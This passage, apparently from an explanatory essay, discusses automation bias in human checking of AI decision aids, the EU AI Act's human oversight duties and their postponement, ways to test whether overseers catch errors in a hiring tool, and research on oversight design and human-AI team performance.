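The paper cites earlier experiments as evidence that people neglect correlations, but it does not test the model on users, and it leaves measuring the overlap in real tasks to future research. The model also holds the user's evidence fixed, so it cannot show whether someone would check more or less. In practice, people can reduce the overlap by looking for information that the tool lacks, as child protection teams with risk scores may have done.

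### Behaviour the models do not explain

Some of the experimental results fit the idea that people weigh effort against accuracy. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not make checking easier or errors more consequential for Skitka's students, and it did not measurably reduce their errors. In the air traffic experiments, people gave more weight to the more reliable aid.

Other results fit the model poorly. Some students in the simulated life-support plant opened the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed its advice. A rational user has no reason to make an effort to get information and then ignore it. Perhaps opening a reading takes little effort and taking it in takes more. But then it's unclear why the students opened the readings at all, unless they did so from habit or because the experimenters had told them to check. It also wouldn't explain the one student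 who took the readings in and still followed the advice.

Students whose aid had failed early also kept checking nearly everything while their trust in it recovered. Under the model, checking should eventually decline as trust grows. This is weaker evidence against the model, because trust can rise without reaching the point at which a person stops checking. An operator who stops only when they estimate the aid's error rate at below 20% should still check every case after lowering their estimate from 40% to 25%.

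People may also choose sensibly based on a mistaken belief, as those who overestimated the AI's answers to the film questions may have done. Making checks easier might not help such people much, because they see little reason to check. They first need a more accurate idea of how often the AI is wrong.

Another difficulty is that researchers cannot directly observe how burdensome people find checking, so they could explain almost any failure to check by assuming it felt burdensome enough. A stronger test would set the price of a check, the loss from an error and the aid's reliability separately, then see whether people stop checking where r × L falls below c.

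### When someone else bears the cost

In the first example, the operator pays for every error, so the fall in their average cost from 20 to 10 is a real saving. Now suppose each error also costs someone else, such as a customer or patient, an amount X that the operator ignores. The aid still saves the operator 10 per case, but it costs other people an average of 10% of X per case. If X is above 100, the aid does more harm than good. For example, if X is 400, the total cost per case rises from 20 to 50.

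The doctor in Chen and colleagues' example likewise benefits from investigating less, while the low-risk patients lose a useful treatment. Chen and colleagues leave the effort of gathering information out of their measure of decision quality, partly because users often bear it privately and others cannot easily observe it. An organisation that looks only at its employees' satisfaction with a tool could miss the harm to the people their decisions affect.

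The aid increases errors only when an error would cost the operator personally between 40 and 200, because they would then check alone but not with the aid. With less at stake, the aid reduces errors. If an error cost them only 30, for example, guessing would cost 15 on average, so they would not pay 20 for a check even without the aid. They would be wrong half the time without it and 10% of the time with it. If an error cost them more than 200, they would check with or without the aid.

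An organisation could therefore try to restore checking by penalising operators more for errors. In the example, the added penalty would have to exceed 100 per error, and it would work only if someone discovered the errors. A tool can also weaken the incentive to check if people who follow its advice can share the blame for mistakes, as Albright suggests judges can.

Making checks easier can lead people to check more, even if errors are not discovered afterwards. In the first example, the operator would go back to checking every case if a check cost less than 10. An organisation could make written answers easier to check by showing people only the most relevant paragraphs of the source, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

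More checking is not always better, because checks may also burden other people. In the second example, about 60% of the checks follow false alarms. Suppose each check also costs someone else 50, such as a healthy person who has to take a medical test. The alarm would still reduce errors from 5% to 0.5%, but the total cost per case would rise from 5 to about 8.3.

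## The European Union's rule on human oversight

Organisations have little reason to make checking easier when errors harm applicants, patients or customers rather than the organisations themselves. The European Union has therefore made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, credit assessment and education, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

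A company cannot avoid these requirements by leaving the final decision to a person. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

### What providers have to make possible

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is the responsibility of the provider, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to enable overseers to:

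- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system, or specify measures that the organisation using the system should take. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

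The duty on automation bias is unusual because it concerns what overseers are aware of. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but warnings had mixed results in the experiments by Skitka and by Kupfer and colleagues.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a recruiter who has to get through 500 applications by Friday has a strong reason to rely on an AI tool's scores, and only the employer can change that deadline.

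### Two people for biometric identification

The Act has an extra rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. The rule might therefore not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest or deportation.

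The value of a second person depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the same thing misleads both, such as a high similarity score on the screen, they could both confirm as many as 20%. The students in Skitka's study made no fewer errors when they had a second crew member.

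### What deployers have to do

A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer with a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

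Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed areas, such as hiring or credit, makes or assists decisions about them.

Deployers may organise their staff as they see fit. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer, although people who checked decision aids tended to do worse when other tasks competed for their attention.

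### A later start

Neither article applies yet. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed both from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review notes that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include much of the software that marks medical images. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

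Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and be exempt from both articles if the same model was on sale before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

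### How to test oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

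Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could pass one even if its oversight is ineffective. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they require expertise and money, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, or whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

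A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents has separate entries for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, and others for reaction times, overload, and the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output. The two entries on automation bias together fit on one page, so the draft is unlikely to set out a detailed experiment. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers, so a weak test could become the usual one.

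Other guidance is less binding. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying both articles. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft international standard. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a voluntary guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists "forced error" as an awareness measure. The name suggests planting mistakes for overseers to find, as Kupfer and colleagues proposed for hiring software.

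The Spanish guide also gives the example of an insulin pump that recommends a wrong dose because a faulty device has misread the patient's blood. The guide's remedy is for a doctor to supervise the prescription. But a doctor who sees only the faulty reading and the recommended dose might approve the dose, because it would be right for that reading. To catch the error, the doctor needs a separate blood test or information about the patient's symptoms.

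### An override button in a hiring tool

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a forklift driver job. An AI tool scores them from 0 to 100, and a recruiter can change any score with an override button. The table gives examples of evidence the company might offer for each ability in Article 14.

| Ability | Evidence that a feature or procedure exists | Evidence that recruiters can use it |
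|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | Recruiters attended a training course | They can pick out applications that the tool is likely to misjudge |
| Stay aware of automation bias | They ticked a box under a warning | They still catch errors after a long run of correct scores |
| Interpret the output | The screen explains each score | They can explain what a score of 62 does and does not mean |
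| Override a score | There is an override button | They correct wrong scores, leave right ones alone, and change who gets an interview |
| Stop the tool | There is a stop button | In a drill, they stop it before it sends rejections, and continue by hand |

Companies may offer even weaker evidence than this. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

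The company could test the override button by planting 20 clear errors among old or invented applications, so no real applicant is harmed. Ten applicants would have high scores despite lacking the required forklift licence, and ten would have low scores because the tool failed to recognise a valid foreign licence. If the recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring applications, they might correct eight of the ten high scores but would not see the ten low ones. They would catch 40% of the errors, even though the button works for every applicant.

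If the recruiter read a random tenth of the 160 lower-scoring applications, they would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Finding one would help the others only if the recruiter then looked for more foreign licences.

The number of overrides is poor evidence by itself. Two recruiters may each override 5% of the scores, even if one is correcting errors and the other is changing scores that were right. The company should also measure how well recruiters do without the tool, since some errors may be hard to spot even then.

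Human oversight also depends on time and authority. Reading 200 applications for three minutes each takes ten hours. If the company allows two hours, the recruiter has 36 seconds per application. A recruiter who needs a manager's approval to override a score, but not to accept one, has a reason to accept it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County may have followed some wrong recommendations for a similar reason.

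Even this test has limits. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, so the company would need to test several recruiters. Recruiters may also check more carefully if they know they are being tested. A missing licence is a clear error, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be met at once. A recruiter would also struggle to notice if the tool gave one ethnic group slightly lower scores. That pattern may be visible only across hundreds of applications, so somebody has to analyse the scores as a whole.

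### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, is a leading critic of such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that these rules legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by creating a false sense of security. An agency can point to the official who approves each decision, and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

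Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Green's claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule. Hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for some of their tool's errors, and most students in one life-support experiment rejected a wrong diagnosis. But radiologists and programmers in other experiments often missed an AI's mistakes. These results support Green's demand for evidence about each tool more than a general conclusion that oversight fails.

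The argument about legitimacy depends on what would happen without an oversight rule. The rule could do more harm than good if the promise of an overseer is what persuades people to accept the tool, but even a weak overseer may prevent some harm if an agency would use the tool anyway. The AI Act is less open to this objection than a policy that relies on oversight alone, because it also sets requirements for areas such as accuracy, data and risk management. However, Article 14 gives particular importance to risks that remain after providers have met those requirements. Overseers may therefore have to catch the errors that engineers could not prevent, much as the operators Bainbridge described were left with the tasks that designers could not automate.

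*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer failures. These systems are not necessarily more harmful. Suppose a weak tool makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the overseer catches 15, leaving five. A better tool makes four errors and the overseer catches one, leaving three. Supervision has become less effective, but fewer errors remain. A company using the better tool should credit the improvement to the tool and not present the overseer as a strong safeguard.

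Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight usually centre on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person it affects. Job applicants may spot errors that a recruiter cannot, such as a licence the system failed to recognise. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the system, but they would also need to know what the system had recorded about them and have a way to correct it.

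### Better interfaces and better jobs

One reply to Green is that designers could make systems easier to supervise. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that users of AI often lack signs that it is failing. Radiologists can see when a patient breathes during an MRI scan and know that the image will be inaccurate, but a recruiter may see the same confident score whether or not the tool has interpreted an application correctly. Buijsman and colleagues propose failure warnings, clearer roles for people and AI, and training that protects skills. The hiring tool could, for example, flag licences in a format it had rarely processed. But AI systems can also give wrong answers with high confidence, so the absence of a warning would not prove that a score was right.

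*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, cites four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, which is all an override button provides, as well as enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly.

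Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, checking borderline cases or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

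In later discussions, they asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. They then designed paper interfaces for these needs. The workshops gathered needs and ideas but did not measure whether the new interfaces would help people catch more errors. What people enjoy may also differ from what works, since someone who checks only the easy tests may be more satisfied but miss the AI's worst mistakes.

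An earlier experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), measured both performance and how people felt about the task. Faas, Bergs and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, such as a low battery or strong wind, the screen listed six possible actions. Depending on their group, people could choose any of the six or were limited to the four, two or one that the AI recommended.

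People who could select only one action decided more accurately, because that action was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people who had at least two, and the difference grew over the ten situations. In the groups with a choice, people who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, though this correlation does not show that feeling autonomous improved their decisions.

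The experiment did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. If the overseer could select only one action and it was wrong, they could not save the drone. A high-risk system with this design would conflict with Article 14 unless it gave the overseer another way to override the AI. Offering two actions seems to preserve some sense of autonomy, but the overseer still could not save the drone if both were wrong.

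People who aren't allowed to override an AI system may find an unofficial way to do it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers who entered applicants' data into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the result. This gave them back some control, but anyone who later checked the system's logs would have seen false information about the applicants.

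### Comparing the pair with each alone

A company also needs to know whether a person and a tool make better decisions together than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

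Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, and did relatively better at creating things such as text. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to worsen them when the AI was better, perhaps because people rejected some of its correct answers.

These experiments used older AI systems, so their averages are not a good guide to current tools. Later results are mixed. In Gommers and colleagues' mammography experiment, the AI alone outperformed the radiologists who used it, but Grimon and Mills estimated that a risk score alone would have done no better than the child protection teams that used it.

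Human oversight may be worthwhile even if it lowers a system's average score, because Article 14 is about preventing harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer might wrongly change several minor decisions but prevent one serious injury. A test of the hiring tool should therefore compare recruiters alone, the tool alone and the two together, and count serious errors separately from minor ones. If recruiters using the tool make no fewer serious errors than the tool alone, the company has no evidence that their oversight protects applicants.
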